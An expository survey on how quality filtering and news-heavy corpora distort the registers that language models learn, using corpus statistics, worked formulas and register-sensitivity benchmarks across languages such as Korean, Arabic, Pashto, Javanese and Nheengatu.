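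Many newer filters select pages for educational value. The best known is FineWeb-Edu, which predicts how a language model would rate English web pages. *Gaperon* (2025) points out that the model was prompted to rate pages by how useful they would be for teaching schoolchildren. An educational filter can select for register as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that an educational classifier can give a text a higher score after it is rewritten in the style of Wikipedia.

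*Organize the Web* found that copying only the proportions of subjects and formats in FineWeb-Edu's selection preserved up to 84% of the filter's benchmark gain. The filter raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 30.3 to 34.3, but the score on Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations, fell from 49.9 to 47.9. The models were small and the two-point drop could be noise, but it is consistent with a filter that selects textbooks over conversation.

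In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language. Most were more likely to keep mainstream English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. African American Language is a dialect, but the stronger effect in those two kinds of text suggests that register also matters.

Filtering seems to remove African American Language more often than other text. An automatic classifier labelled 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of documents in its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. In C4, an older English corpus, a list of banned words removed 37% of documents with this label and 8% of documents overall. These counts are rough, because native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the labelled texts they checked. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names.

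Model builders now apply English standards of quality to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about five million web pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with English quality filters. They then trained a classifier to predict those scores from the original pages, and kept the top 10% of documents in each language.

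The team's models did about as well on benchmarks as models trained with earlier multilingual filters, and tests of regional knowledge showed no harm. For languages with few benchmarks, the team checked whether the classifier scored synthetic encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages, so a classifier could pass only by scoring one register above the rest.

In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) kept Romanian FineWeb2 pages with an educational score of at least 3.5 out of 5. The remaining texts were longer on average, and the mix of subjects changed. Food pages had similar shares in Romanian and English before filtering, but filtering raised their share in Romanian and lowered it in English. A filter's effect in English therefore does not reliably predict its effect in other languages. Their classifier also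 labels each page's format, so it could be used to measure the change in register too.

Filters can also measure quality differently. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compares the pages that FineWeb-Edu and another English filter, DCLM, rate highly. Only 368 sites appeared in the top 1,000 for both. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to score documents partly by length, because its examples of good text happened to be shorter than the bad ones.

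### What filtering gains

An unfiltered crawl would also misrepresent everyday writing, because it would contain more betting spam, keyword lists and garbled text. In the western South Slavic crawl, 15% of the texts came from machine-made sites before the team removed them.

Models trained on filtered text usually score higher. Burchell and colleagues found that an English model trained on the cleaned version of HPLT 2.0 did considerably better than one trained on the uncleaned version. In FineWeb2, filtering improved scores in all nine test languages. The learned filters in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) did better than FineWeb2's rules.

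It is less clear how strict a filter should be. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models, each on 100 billion tokens from HPLT 3.0. The model trained on the documents with the lowest quality scores was clearly worse than the other two. The model trained on the documents with the highest scores was not clearly better than the one trained on a random sample, possibly because its text was less varied. French gave similar results. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* likewise concludes that quality classifiers help by removing bad text, rather than by finding text that resembles their good examples. Simple rules can also be too strict, and *propella-1* (2026) cites a finding that they remove 18% of high-quality tokens.

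*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found in its German experiments that models trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set consistently beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered set. The difference from HPLT's results may arise because HPLT scores quality with simple rules, while the German team used strong language models to judge coherence, factual density and clarity of explanation.

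The benchmarks in these studies mostly test knowledge, reading and reasoning, so a filter could remove every forum thread and still raise the scores. There is a strong case for removing the worst text, but keeping only the top 10% is riskier for everyday language because the benchmarks would probably not show the loss.

### Checking each step

A builder can find out which steps remove which registers by following a sample of pages through the pipeline:

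1. Take a random sample of raw pages from sites known to be in the language. Using the language identifier to find them would hide its errors.
2. Have a speaker open each page in a browser and label its register before any text extraction.
3. Run the full pipeline on the whole crawl, and record after each step which of the sampled pages remain. Deduplicating the sample on its own would miss most copies, which are elsewhere in the crawl.
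4. For each register, divide the number of pages left after a step by the number before it. This is the register's survival rate.

Here is an invented result for 2,000 pages:

| After this step | News | Forum | Other | News share | Forum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 800 | 300 | 900 | 40% | 15% |
| Text extraction | 780 | 210 | 810 | 43% | 12% |
| Minimum length | 750 | 150 | 700 | 47% | 9% |
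| Language identification | 740 | 130 | 680 | 48% | 8% |
| Deduplication | 500 | 125 | 575 | 42% | 10% |
| Quality filter | 400 | 40 | 360 | 50% | 5% |

The news share rises by only ten percentage points overall, while the forum share falls by two thirds. Deduplication lowers the news share and raises the forum share, partly offsetting the other steps. The quality filter reduces forum text the most, keeping 80% of news pages but only 32% of forum pages.

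A register's new share is its old share multiplied by its survival rate and divided by the overall survival rate. For forums at the last step, that is 10.4% × 0.32 / 0.667 = 5%. With 125 forum pages going into the filter, their true survival rate could be from about 24% to 41%, still far below the rate for news. Estimates for rarer registers require a larger sample, or extra pages chosen for their register and excluded when calculating the overall shares.

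Comparing the number of words on each page before and after extraction is also useful, because a thread that has lost all its replies still counts as one surviving document.

Builders who start from a finished corpus can check some of the later steps. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2 before and after filtering, so anyone can run a register classifier on the two versions. HPLT 2.0 is also available before and after cleaning, and with HPLT 4.0, Oepen and colleagues plan to release the full pool of documents from before deduplication and filtering.

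## How a news-heavy corpus affects grammar and vocabulary

A corpus of mostly news has too few of the forms people use to greet, question, thank or contradict one another, and too many names, quotations and long noun phrases. English news differs from everyday English mostly in how often each form appears, but Korean and Arabic news almost entirely lacks some of the most common everyday forms.

### What English news lacks

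The linguist Geoffrey Leech, in *English Grammar in Conversation*, compared conversation with fiction, news and academic prose, using a corpus of about 20 million words. He rated each feature by how strongly it favours conversation over all three kinds of writing:

| Feature | Examples | Leech's rating |
|---|---|---|
| First and second person | *I*, *you* | Much commoner in conversation |
| Questions and commands | *What for?* | Much commoner in conversation |
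| Contractions | *don't*, *she's* | Much commoner in conversation |
| Familiar forms of address | *mum*, *mate* | Nearly confined to speech |
| Discourse markers and responses | *well*, *I mean*, *yeah* | Nearly confined to speech |
| Polite formulas | *sorry*, *could you* | Nearly confined to speech |
| Nouns | | Much rarer in conversation |

Grammatical units are also shorter in conversation. A spoken unit that isn't part of a larger one averages five or six words, compared with about 17 for a written sentence, as Leech reports in *Grammars of Spoken English* (2000). Over a third of these spoken units contain no clause, as in *Any luck?* or *Thirty pence please*.

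Leech's ratings come without counts, but other sources supply some. Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Counting trees*, compared speech and writing in English and Slovenian using treebanks, which are corpora in which linguists have marked the grammar of every sentence. The study gives word counts for each treebank with and without discourse markers, hesitations and self-corrections, so the difference shows how common these are:

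| Language | Per 1,000 words of speech | Per 1,000 words of writing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37 | 1.4 | 27 |
| Slovenian | 106 | 0.9 | 120 |

The Slovenian comparison of speech with writing is closer to a comparison of conversation with news than the English one is. Newspapers, magazines and online news supply about 65% of the written Slovenian text, and private conversations supply 38% of the speech. In the English treebank, news is only 12% of the writing, and conversation is 20% of the speech, which also includes speeches and courtroom transcripts. Some of the gap between the two languages may come from transcribers' habits, because one transcriber may write down every *um* and another may leave most of them out.

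Contractions are rare in news. In the LOB corpus of British texts from 1961, they occur about twice per 1,000 words in news reports and once per 1,000 in editorials. Newspaper style has probably become less formal since.

Pronoun use varies widely between kinds of conversation. *DailyDialog* is a collection of everyday English dialogues for language learners, and *Chatbots language design* (2021) found second-person pronouns about 20 times as common in it as third-person ones. Three tourist assistants answering enquiries by text used second-person pronouns 29 to 54% as often as in *DailyDialog*. Friends discuss each other, whereas tourist assistants discuss practical matters such as opening hours, so a single frequency for "conversation" is an average over quite different situations.

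Counting pronouns works less well in languages that often omit them. In *MINT* (2021), a corpus of Portuguese news and related texts, hard news has about one personal pronoun for every four sentences, and the other kinds of text have about one for every three. The real difference may be larger, because Portuguese verbs usually show the person by themselves, and a pronoun count misses verbs like *quero* ("I want") when they appear without a pronoun. Studies of such languages should count verb endings too.

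Personal pronouns in the Portuguese hard news occur only in quotations. Quotations give a news corpus some first-person and second-person forms, but they are an unrepresentative sample of speech because reporters mostly quote officials, experts and witnesses, and tend to leave out hesitations and false starts.

### What news has too much of

News is full of names because reporters have to identify people their readers have never met. It is also full of nominalisations, which are nouns that stand for whole events. A reporter might write "The council's rejection of the appeal followed a second inspection," where a parent might say "They looked at it again and still said no." The reporter's sentence has four nouns and one verb, while the parent's has two verbs and no nouns.

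Headlines compress language even further. Leech uses the headline *Elderly care crisis warning*, which has no verb, to show that units without a clause occur in writing as well as in speech. The resemblance is limited, though, because a headline packs in as much information as possible, while a spoken question like *Any luck?* leaves out whatever the listener already knows.

Reported speech has its own grammar in some languages. German reporters often put another person's words in a special subjunctive, so *Sie habe nichts gewusst* means that she knew nothing, according to her. In conversation, most Germans would use the ordinary *Sie hat* and add *sagt sie* ("she says") if the source mattered. If a model's German training data is mostly news, the subjunctive will be far more common in that data than in conversation at home.

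### Korean verb endings

Korean speakers choose the ending of a sentence's final verb partly by their relationship to the listener. *LoCar* (2026), which presents a test for in-car assistants, describes three styles common in modern conversation. The formal polite style suits strangers, announcements and safety warnings. The informal polite style is the most widespread in speech, and close friends and family use the casual one. Newspapers normally use a fourth style, the plain one.

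Sentence type can change the ending too. *Vector Space Morphology with Linear Discriminative Learning* (2021) lists the plain forms of *manna-*, "to meet", and the table below adds those of the three conversational styles:

| Style | Statement | Question | Command | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal polite | *mannamnida* | *mannamnikka* | *mannasipsio* | *mannapsida* |
| Informal polite | *mannayo* | *mannayo* | *mannayo* | *mannayo* |
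| Casual | *manna* | *manna* | *manna* | *manna* |
| Plain | *mannanda* | *mannani* | *mannara* | *mannaja* |

The table has ten different forms, but newspaper reports mostly use only *mannanda* and its past tense. Outside quotations, a reporter has little reason to ask the reader a question, give an order or propose a meeting. In English, by contrast, *meet* has the same form in *they meet*, *do you meet?*, *meet him!* and *let's meet*. A model can learn that form from news and needs other text only to learn the words around it.

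*A Corpus-linguistic Study on the Sentence-endings Used in Television News* (Choi, 2018) found both polite styles in Korean broadcasts, but the informal one was much less common than the formal one. Adding transcripts of television news to a newspaper corpus would therefore still leave it with many plain and formal endings and too few of the endings that people use most in speech.

Japan's Korean-language schools, where many pupils grow up in a mainly Japanese-speaking society, offer a human parallel. Kwon (2026) compared speech from eight documentary films and seven classroom recordings with a corpus of Korean from South Korea. The school community tended to use expressions typical of written Korean, which may help explain why its speech can sound unnatural to South Koreans. Japanese has presumably influenced its speech too, so reliance on written Korean can't be the whole explanation. A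 model trained on news can be expected to show a similar fault, producing sentences that are grammatical but sound wrong to a native speaker.

### Arabic and other diglossic languages

In a diglossic language, the everyday form may be a different word altogether:

| Meaning | Standard Arabic, as in news | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| What do you want? (to a man) | *mādhā turīd?* | *ʿāyiz ēh?* |
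| now | *al-ān* | *dilwaʾti* |
| he will not go | *lan yadhhab* | *mish hayrūh* |

News in standard Arabic will almost never contain *dilwaʾti*, the Egyptian Arabic word for "now", however much of it a builder collects. A model has to learn the word from the small part of its training text that is in Egyptian Arabic. The same applies to everyday spoken forms in Tamil and Sinhala, two South Asian languages whose written varieties differ sharply from speech.

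### One grammar or two

Linguists disagree about whether speech and writing share a grammar, and the answer affects what a model can learn from news. If they have separate grammars, even an unlimited amount of news would leave out some of the grammar of speech. If they share a grammar but use its structures at different rates, a large enough news corpus contains nearly all of them but gives the model misleading frequencies.

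Leech describes Jim Miller and Regina Weinert's 1998 argument that constructions typical of spontaneous speech do not occur in writing unless the writer is representing conversation. He prefers the view that speakers and writers draw on the same repertoire but use its forms with very different probabilities. He points out that a form missing from several million words could still turn up in a larger sample.

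Dobrovoljc's results seem to support Miller and Weinert. In both English and Slovenian, most of the grammatical structures in the spoken treebank never occur in the written one. But this result is affected by how a structure is defined. Dobrovoljc counts each word, together with everything that depends on it directly or indirectly, as one structure, and ignores which particular words they are. *She stayed while I lit the fire* contains seven structures, from the single word *the* up to the whole sentence. Small structures recur constantly, but most long ones are nearly unique, so many would also appear in only one of two samples of writing. The written treebanks are also small, with about 113,000 words of English and 228,000 of Slovenian, excluding punctuation.

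The small overlap in the treebanks, however, is likely to be partly a result of their size. In *Learned Construction Grammars Converge Across Registers Given Increased Exposure* (2021), a program learned a separate set of constructions from each register. In every language tested, the sets became more alike as the program received more text. Dunn found the same in 35 languages in *Exposure and Emergence in Usage-Based Grammar* (2022). The program is much simpler than a language model, and the experiments measure which constructions it has learned, not whether it would use them at the right rate.

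For English, Leech's view seems the better guide. A corpus with billions of words of news will contain *you better* and *what you doing?* somewhere, if only in quotations, but far too rarely. For a language with little text, or one with a distinct spoken variety, Miller and Weinert's position may fit better in practice, because the spoken forms are absent from the corpus altogether.

Dunn also found that vocabulary grows faster than grammar as the amount of text increases. Adding more news to a corpus will therefore keep introducing new words long after it has stopped introducing many new constructions.

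### The mixture formula

The overall frequency of a form in a corpus depends on two things: how common it is in each register, and how much of the corpus each register supplies. Multiply the two for every register and add the results:

frequency in the corpus = (share of register 1 × frequency in register 1) + (share of register 2 × frequency in register 2) + …

Suppose a second-person form occurs 0.2 times per 1,000 words in news and 10 times in conversation, and the corpus contains nothing else. These numbers are illustrative:

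| Mix of news and conversation | Contribution of news | Contribution of conversation | Total per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.30 × 10 = 3.00 | 3.14 |

Second-person forms are about 14 times rarer in the first mix than in real conversation, and about three times rarer in the second. The second mix has six times as much conversation as the first and about four and a half times as many second-person forms.

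The frequency of forms that reporters favour changes much less. If a nominalisation occurs 8 times per 1,000 words in news and once in conversation, it occurs 7.65 times in the first mix and 5.9 times in the second, a drop of under a quarter. A corpus with 30% conversation would therefore still give a model many examples of the grammar of news.

The shares in the formula must be shares of words, because the frequencies are per 1,000 words. If 5% of a corpus's documents are conversations, but each is only a third as long as a news report, conversation makes up 1.7% of the words. The second-person form then occurs 0.37 times per 1,000 words, about half the rate calculated from the share of documents.

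In a diglossic language, news adds almost nothing to the frequency of colloquial forms. FineWeb2 has about 73 pages in standard Arabic for every page labelled as Egyptian. If pages in the two varieties are equally long, a form that occurs 10 times per 1,000 words in Egyptian and never in standard Arabic occurs about 0.14 times per 1,000 words in the two combined.

### Why a model does not simply blend registers

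The corpus averages 0.69 of these forms per 1,000 words, but few of its texts are close to that average. News reports have about 0.2 and conversations about 10, and a model that always predicted 0.69 would be wrong about both. The preceding words usually indicate a text's register, so the model can adjust its predictions to match.

The size of the adjustment follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Before reading anything, the best guess in the 95/5 mix is a 5% chance that the text is conversation. Suppose the next word is one that is 50 times commoner in conversation than in news:

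probability of conversation = (0.05 × 50) / (0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1) = 2.5 / 3.45 = 72%

The second-person form above is also 50 times more common in conversation, and the result in the mixture table is the same. Conversation supplies 0.50 of its 0.69 occurrences per 1,000 words, or 72%. After one second-person form appears in a text, the expected frequency of such forms in the rest of the text rises from 0.69 to about 7.3 per 1,000 words.

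A second word of this kind settles the matter in most mixes:

| Share of conversation in the corpus | After one such word | After two such words |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 71% |

The probabilities in the last column are somewhat too high because they are calculated as if the two words were independent evidence. A news report that quotes a witness saying *you* once may well quote the same witness saying it again. Even so, a model trained on little conversational text needs only a few more words to recognise conversation.

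Real texts contain much more evidence than one or two words. For example, Henriksson and colleagues trained a register classifier that needs only the start of a page.

### Register differences in 60 languages

Registers differ enough that a much simpler method can recognise them in many languages. Li and colleagues collected tweets, Wikipedia articles and general web pages in 60 languages, taking the tweets and web pages for each language from a single country to keep regional differences from interfering. They cut the text into samples of 10,000 words and ranked 5,000 common words or letter sequences by frequency in each sample. They selected these words and sequences from film subtitles, news commentary and Bible translations, so that the selection did not depend on the texts being compared.

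Two samples with similar rankings probably come from the same source. Depending on the language, a fixed similarity cut-off correctly classified 88 to 100% of sample pairs as coming from the same source or different ones. Accuracy was at least 95% in 49 of the 60 languages, and lowest in Hindi and Japanese.

The results include three diglossic languages, with scores of 99% for Arabic, 96% for Tamil and 100% for Sinhala. Most other languages score just as high, so the scores are too close to the maximum to show whether diglossia widens the gap between registers.

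Li and colleagues compared whole frequency rankings and found that web text closely resembled Wikipedia in Hindi and nine other South Asian languages, including Bengali, Kannada and Malayalam. In Amharic it resembled tweets, and in Tagalog it resembled neither. Bengali, Kannada and Malayalam are also among the languages with the highest shares of narrative text in HPLT 3.0, much of it probably news. Their web text may resemble Wikipedia because most of it is edited prose, but Li and colleagues did not examine which words or grammatical forms caused the resemblance. Tweets and Wikipedia articles are also not equivalent to conversation and news, since many tweets are announcements to strangers.

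### When the context gives no help

If a model can infer the register so easily from context, a skewed corpus should do little damage in the middle of a conversation. It matters more at the start, when there is little context. Given an empty prompt, a base model trained on the 95/5 mix should write news about 95% of the time. A short prompt such as *The school roof* provides almost no evidence that the text should be anything else.

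The context can also mislead the model. A user might write a careful, formal request for a text message to a friend, and the request would be closer in style to a news report or business letter than to the message. The model has to give more weight to what the user asks for than to how the request is written. Instruction tuning can considerably change how a model handles such requests, and the next section covers tests of what trained models do.

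### Forms the model has hardly seen

Recognising the register does not help a model that has seen too few examples of the form it needs. The cleaned Faroese text in HPLT has 93 million words. Suppose 1% of it, or 930,000 words, is everyday conversation, and a certain verb form occurs once per million words of conversation and never in news. The expected number of examples is then 0.93, and there is a 39% chance that the corpus contains none.

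If conversation made up 30% of the same corpus, there would be about 28 examples on average. The English part of HPLT 3.0 has 16 trillion tokens, so even a 1% share of conversation would supply well over 100,000 examples. In English, the same skew therefore mainly affects the model's default register, but in Faroese it can also prevent the model from learning conversational forms.

In languages with many verb endings, each verb form appears less often in a given amount of text. English *want* goes with *I*, *you*, *we* and *they*, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Slovenian speakers say *hočem* for "I want" and *hočeš* for "you want", and they usually leave out the pronoun. Second-person forms like *hočeš* are rare in news, and every verb has its own.

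A model can sometimes produce a verb form that is missing from its training data. Many Slovenian second-person forms end in *-š*, so a model trained on common verbs with this ending can extend it to others. It cannot infer irregular forms, slang or informal spellings this way.

### Vocabulary in PashtoCorp

PashtoCorp, Rahman's corpus of 1.25 billion words, provides a direct test of what news adds to vocabulary. Rahman removed one group of sources at a time and counted how many word types (distinct spellings) disappeared from the corpus. Further tests took XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model behind the register classifier, and continued its pretraining on text from what remained:

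| Group removed | Share of documents | Share of word types lost | Perplexity after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web crawls | 51.5% | 30.1% | 6.58 |
| Wikipedia | 0.7% | 1.3% | 6.41 |
| SWN, a small source | 0.4% | 0.1% | 6.40 |
| Books and reports | 0.6% | 35.1% | 6.38 |
| Afghan news sites | 4.5% | 3.0% | 6.31 |
| Radio news | 35.6% | 0.9% | 6.20 |

Books and reports make up 0.6% of the documents but supply 2.2 million word types found in no other source, or 35% of the total. Radio news makes up 35.6% of the documents but supplies only 55,000 such types, or 0.9%. These figures overstate the difference in useful vocabulary.

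Books are long, so they supply 6.5% of the words, not 0.6%. They still add about 27 unique word types per 1,000 words, compared with about 0.25 for radio news. However, the books come from PDF files, and a scanning error or a word broken at the end of a line would count as a new type even if it occurred only once. Rahman doesn't report how many of the 2.2 million types are real words.

The test is also harder for radio news, because many of the same broadcasters' words probably remain in the general web crawls after the radio sources are removed. The 0.9% therefore measures what the radio sources add to a corpus that already contains plenty of news. They would add more to a corpus with no other news.

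Counting unique word types would also undervalue conversation, because it ignores how often each word is used. Leech found that conversation has a less varied vocabulary than any of the three written registers, because speakers rely on a small set of favourite words and phrases. A large collection of chats might therefore add few new types to a corpus and still give a model most of what it lacks.

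Checking the corpus against words that people need is more useful. PashtoCorp contains all 164 words from personal names in a standard Pashto name recognition test, and 97.9% of the words from names of every kind. It contains 91.6% of the word types in the social media posts that supplied Rahman's list of missing words. The name test is easy partly because its text comes from Wikipedia, which PashtoCorp includes, but the gap is what one would expect from a corpus with a lot of news and very little informal writing.

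### What the perplexity results show

Removing radio news made perplexity worse, raising it from 6.06 on the full corpus to 6.20, though Rahman reports the change as a slight improvement. Lower perplexity is better. The two runs are also not comparable, because the model trained for 750 steps on the full corpus and only 400 in each removal test. The right comparison would have been a 400-step run on the full corpus, which Rahman did not do.

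Among the removal tests, removing the general web crawls gave the worst perplexity and removing radio news gave the best. The run without SWN is a rough substitute for the missing full-corpus run, since SWN supplies only 0.4% of the documents. Compared with that run's perplexity of 6.40, removing radio news improved perplexity by about 3%, and removing the web crawls worsened it by about 3%.

This supports Rahman's explanation that radio news is repetitive, so the model learns more from other text in the same number of steps. The support is weak because the differences are small and Rahman reports one run per group. Chance differences between runs could be nearly as large. Removing Wikipedia or the books made almost no difference compared with removing SWN, so the 35% of word types found only in books had little measurable effect on prediction. Most of those types are presumably very rare.

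Each training run also used at most 100 million words, about 8% of the corpus, so removing a large group changed which text the model was trained on but not how much. A longer run might rank the groups differently.

The test text also came from PashtoCorp, so perplexity measures how well the model predicts more of the same mix. A model could improve its perplexity without getting better at informal Pashto. When Rahman used the social media posts to test whether models could recognise offensive language, the extra pretraining barely changed the F1 score, which was 94.1 before and 94.0 after. Rahman attributes this to the lack of conversational text in the corpus, but the original score was so high that even suitable text might not have raised it much.

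## Testing a model's command of everyday language

A model can understand everyday language and still write it badly, so understanding and writing need separate tests. The easiest test is to measure perplexity on texts in different registers. Testers can also give a model the same task in formal and casual wording, compare its writing with people's, or ask native speakers to judge the writing without knowing its source.

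### Perplexity on matched texts

Measuring perplexity requires only some texts and access to the model's probabilities, which usually means using an open model. The texts should have the same content in each register. Otherwise, a difference in subject could look like a difference in register.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), published in September, gives perplexities for the same medical facts in four registers under a small open model, Gemma-2-2B-it:

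| Register | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 |
| Patient | 13.1 |
| Colloquial | 51.6 |
| Clinical note | 62.0 |

The colloquial versions are much harder to predict than the textbook ones, but the doctors' clinical notes, which are not everyday language, are harder still. Perplexity rises with anything unusual, including abbreviations and missing words.

Some kinds of text are also harder for any model to predict. *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature* (January 2026) describes simple word-prediction models for Bangla, some trained and tested on news and others on literature. The literature models had higher perplexity. A mismatch in register can't explain the difference, because each model was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on. The study attributes the difference to literature's richer vocabulary and more varied sentences.

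Comparing two models on the same texts avoids this problem. Suppose model A has a perplexity of 20 on news and 60 on chat messages, while model B, which uses the same tokenizer, has 22 and 35. The messages are the same for both models, so A's much higher perplexity on them points to a weakness in A.

Perplexity is also an average per token, and casual sentences are often shorter. Suppose a formal sentence has 12 tokens and a perplexity of 10, and its casual version has 8 tokens and a perplexity of 25. The improbability of a whole sentence, in bits, is the number of tokens times the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity:

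- formal: 12 × 3.32 = 40 bits
- casual: 8 × 4.64 = 37 bits

The model gives the casual sentence a slightly higher total probability, even though its perplexity is two and a half times as high. Reporting both total probability and perplexity is useful when comparing texts with the same meaning.

Low perplexity on chat messages shows that a model predicts such text well once a chat is under way, but the model may not write that way when a user asks for a message.

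### Why high grammar scores don't settle the question

The most widely used multilingual grammar test, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), also uses probabilities. It contains 128,321 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Each pair consists of a real sentence and a copy with one word changed so that the subject and verb no longer agree, as in *The boys walk* and *The boys walks*. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

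When the test came out in April 2025, the two best of the 42 models tested, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, both averaged 90.2%. In the 10% of languages with the most web text, they scored about 98%. These scores don't necessarily mean that the models have mastered the grammar of these languages, including the grammar of conversation.

But the test covers only agreement, and *the boys walk* is correct in both a news report and a chat, so a model could learn the rule from news alone. Jumelet and colleagues also left out collections of spoken language, sentences in which speakers correct themselves, and sentences labeled as unusual in style.

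The test includes some forms that news lacks. In 63 languages, at least ten pairs have a second-person subject before the verb. However, the test requires an explicit subject in every sentence, but Slovenian speakers usually leave out *ti* ("you") before a verb like *hočeš*. A model can therefore pass by matching the verb to a pronoun that people rarely say.

Even very small models, which are unlikely to hold a good conversation, do well on the test. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls the test fairly simple and notes that models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% across European languages.

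The same method could test register. A tester would take two grammatical ways of saying the same thing, such as the Welsh *ni wn* and *dw i ddim yn gwybod* ("I do not know"), and put each one after a formal text and after a chat between friends. The colloquial form should be more probable, relative to the formal one, after the chat. If the model still rates *ni wn* as more probable there, it has a problem with register that no agreement test can detect.

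### The same task in formal and casual wording

Tasks with correct answers test understanding more directly. If two versions of a task differ only in wording, any difference in score should come from the wording.

*LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tests models on reading comprehension, question answering, reasoning and translation in 20 languages of Indonesia. For Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, native speakers translated every item twice, once into the polite register used with bosses, parents and some strangers, and once into the casual register used with friends. "Me" is *kula* in polite Javanese and *aku* in casual Javanese. Fewer than 60% of the distinct words in either Javanese version also occur in the other.

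In these tests, published in August 2025, every model, including Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, did better on casual than on polite Javanese in every task. Aji and Cohn think this is because people mostly write casual Javanese online, and even the Javanese Wikipedia is largely in the casual register.

Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. Aji and Cohn suggest that speakers of these two languages use their polite registers more often, including online. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Sundanese Wikipedia is also written in casual language, which should have given casual Sundanese some advantage.

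The casual versions are not really conversation. One says that Muawiyah and his soldiers won after a battle against the Romans, which is an encyclopedia sentence in casual words. The test therefore measures whether a model knows casual vocabulary much more than whether it can follow friends talking. Reading comprehension is a particularly weak test of either, because a model can often answer a "when" question by picking out the only date in the passage.

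A Bengali study also found a weakness in formal language. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, tested four small classifiers that rate how positive or negative a text is, on a scale from −1 to 1. They used 7,350 Bengali sentences with English translations. If a classifier rates a sentence 0.5 in Bengali and 0.8 in English, its error is 0.3. The sentences are in either Sadhu, an older literary form of Bengali, or Cholito, the modern standard:

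| Classifier | Mean error, Cholito | Mean error, Sadhu | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 0.266 | 0.286 | 8% |
| mDistilBERT | 0.379 | 0.456 | 20% |
| Tabularis | 0.161 | 0.239 | 48% |
| IndicBERT | 0.292 | 0.459 | 57% |

All four models did worse on Sadhu, two of them much worse. XLM-T worsened the least, even though its developers tuned it on social media posts, where Sadhu must be rare. Lia and Roy Dipta attribute this result to the model's large and varied pretraining data.

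The measure compares a classifier's results on Sadhu and Cholito Bengali, so it does not count a mistake that the classifier makes in both. Unless the Sadhu and Cholito sentences match in content, part of the gap could also come from differences in topic. Modern Bengali newspapers use Cholito, as does informal writing, so good results on it don't show that a classifier can handle a chat.

The Javanese and Bengali results suggest that a model is weak in whichever register is scarce in its training text. That is usually the everyday register, but sometimes it is the formal one. The slang, odd spellings and missing context of casual language don't explain these results, because models did worse on polite Javanese and Sadhu, which are both careful, regular varieties. Neither study counted the registers in the models' training data, so scarcity is an inference. A tester should measure the corpus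 first rather than assume that the everyday register will be the weak one.

### Frontier models on a diagnosis task

In Chinese and English, the strongest models of late 2026 hardly react to register in a task of this kind. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, published in November, started from 400 real hospital cases and prepared six versions of each. One version was in neutral medical prose, and the others sounded very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal or medically well informed. All six contained the same facts. These are the shares of correct diagnoses, from the worst register to the best:

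| Model | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9–99.1% | 98.0–98.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.5–98.2% | 98.4–99.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.7–97.8% | 97.2–97.7% |

Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference between registers. But Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, was right only 63 to 66% of the time in Chinese, and its scores varied about as little by register, so high scores can't be the only reason the differences are small. Gemma's answers also changed a lot from run to run, so its result is less reliable.

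The task was also easier than a conversation, because each model received a short, complete record, whereas a real patient may not mention an important symptom until somebody asks. Xia cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which an AI system talked with patients, and the way they spoke did change its advice. Chinese and English also have far more web text than most languages, so Xia's result can't be extended to Pashto or Faroese.

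Xia also shows that a poor measure can create a false register effect. Many studies count how many of a case's standard medical terms reappear in the model's answer. By that measure, answers appeared to lose 6.85 percentage points of information in the non-standard registers, because the models had repeated the patients' own words instead of the medical terms. The content of the answers was the same.

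### Spontaneous speech in Nheengatu

*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare test on real speech. The team built a system that translates between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. They tested it on articles of the Brazilian constitution, dictionary example sentences and transcripts of spontaneous speech.

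The translations were scored with chrF++, which compares a translation with a human one by counting the short sequences of characters and words that the two share. Scores run from 0 to 100, and leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something does.

The metric has serious weaknesses in a language without a settled spelling. For one sentence, the system wrote *siía pixana ta uiku tatá rendá ruaki* where the human translation has *siyawa pixana uiku tata rēda ruaki*. The two differ mainly in accents and nasal marks, yet the score is only 42. The metric also penalizes repetition too lightly, since a correct translation written out three times would still score 71.

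The table gives the scores for translation into Nheengatu, before and after the team added 3,408 sentence pairs to the training data:

| Test text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Dictionary sentences | 60.7 | 60.0 |
| Spontaneous speech | 23.1 | 46.8 |

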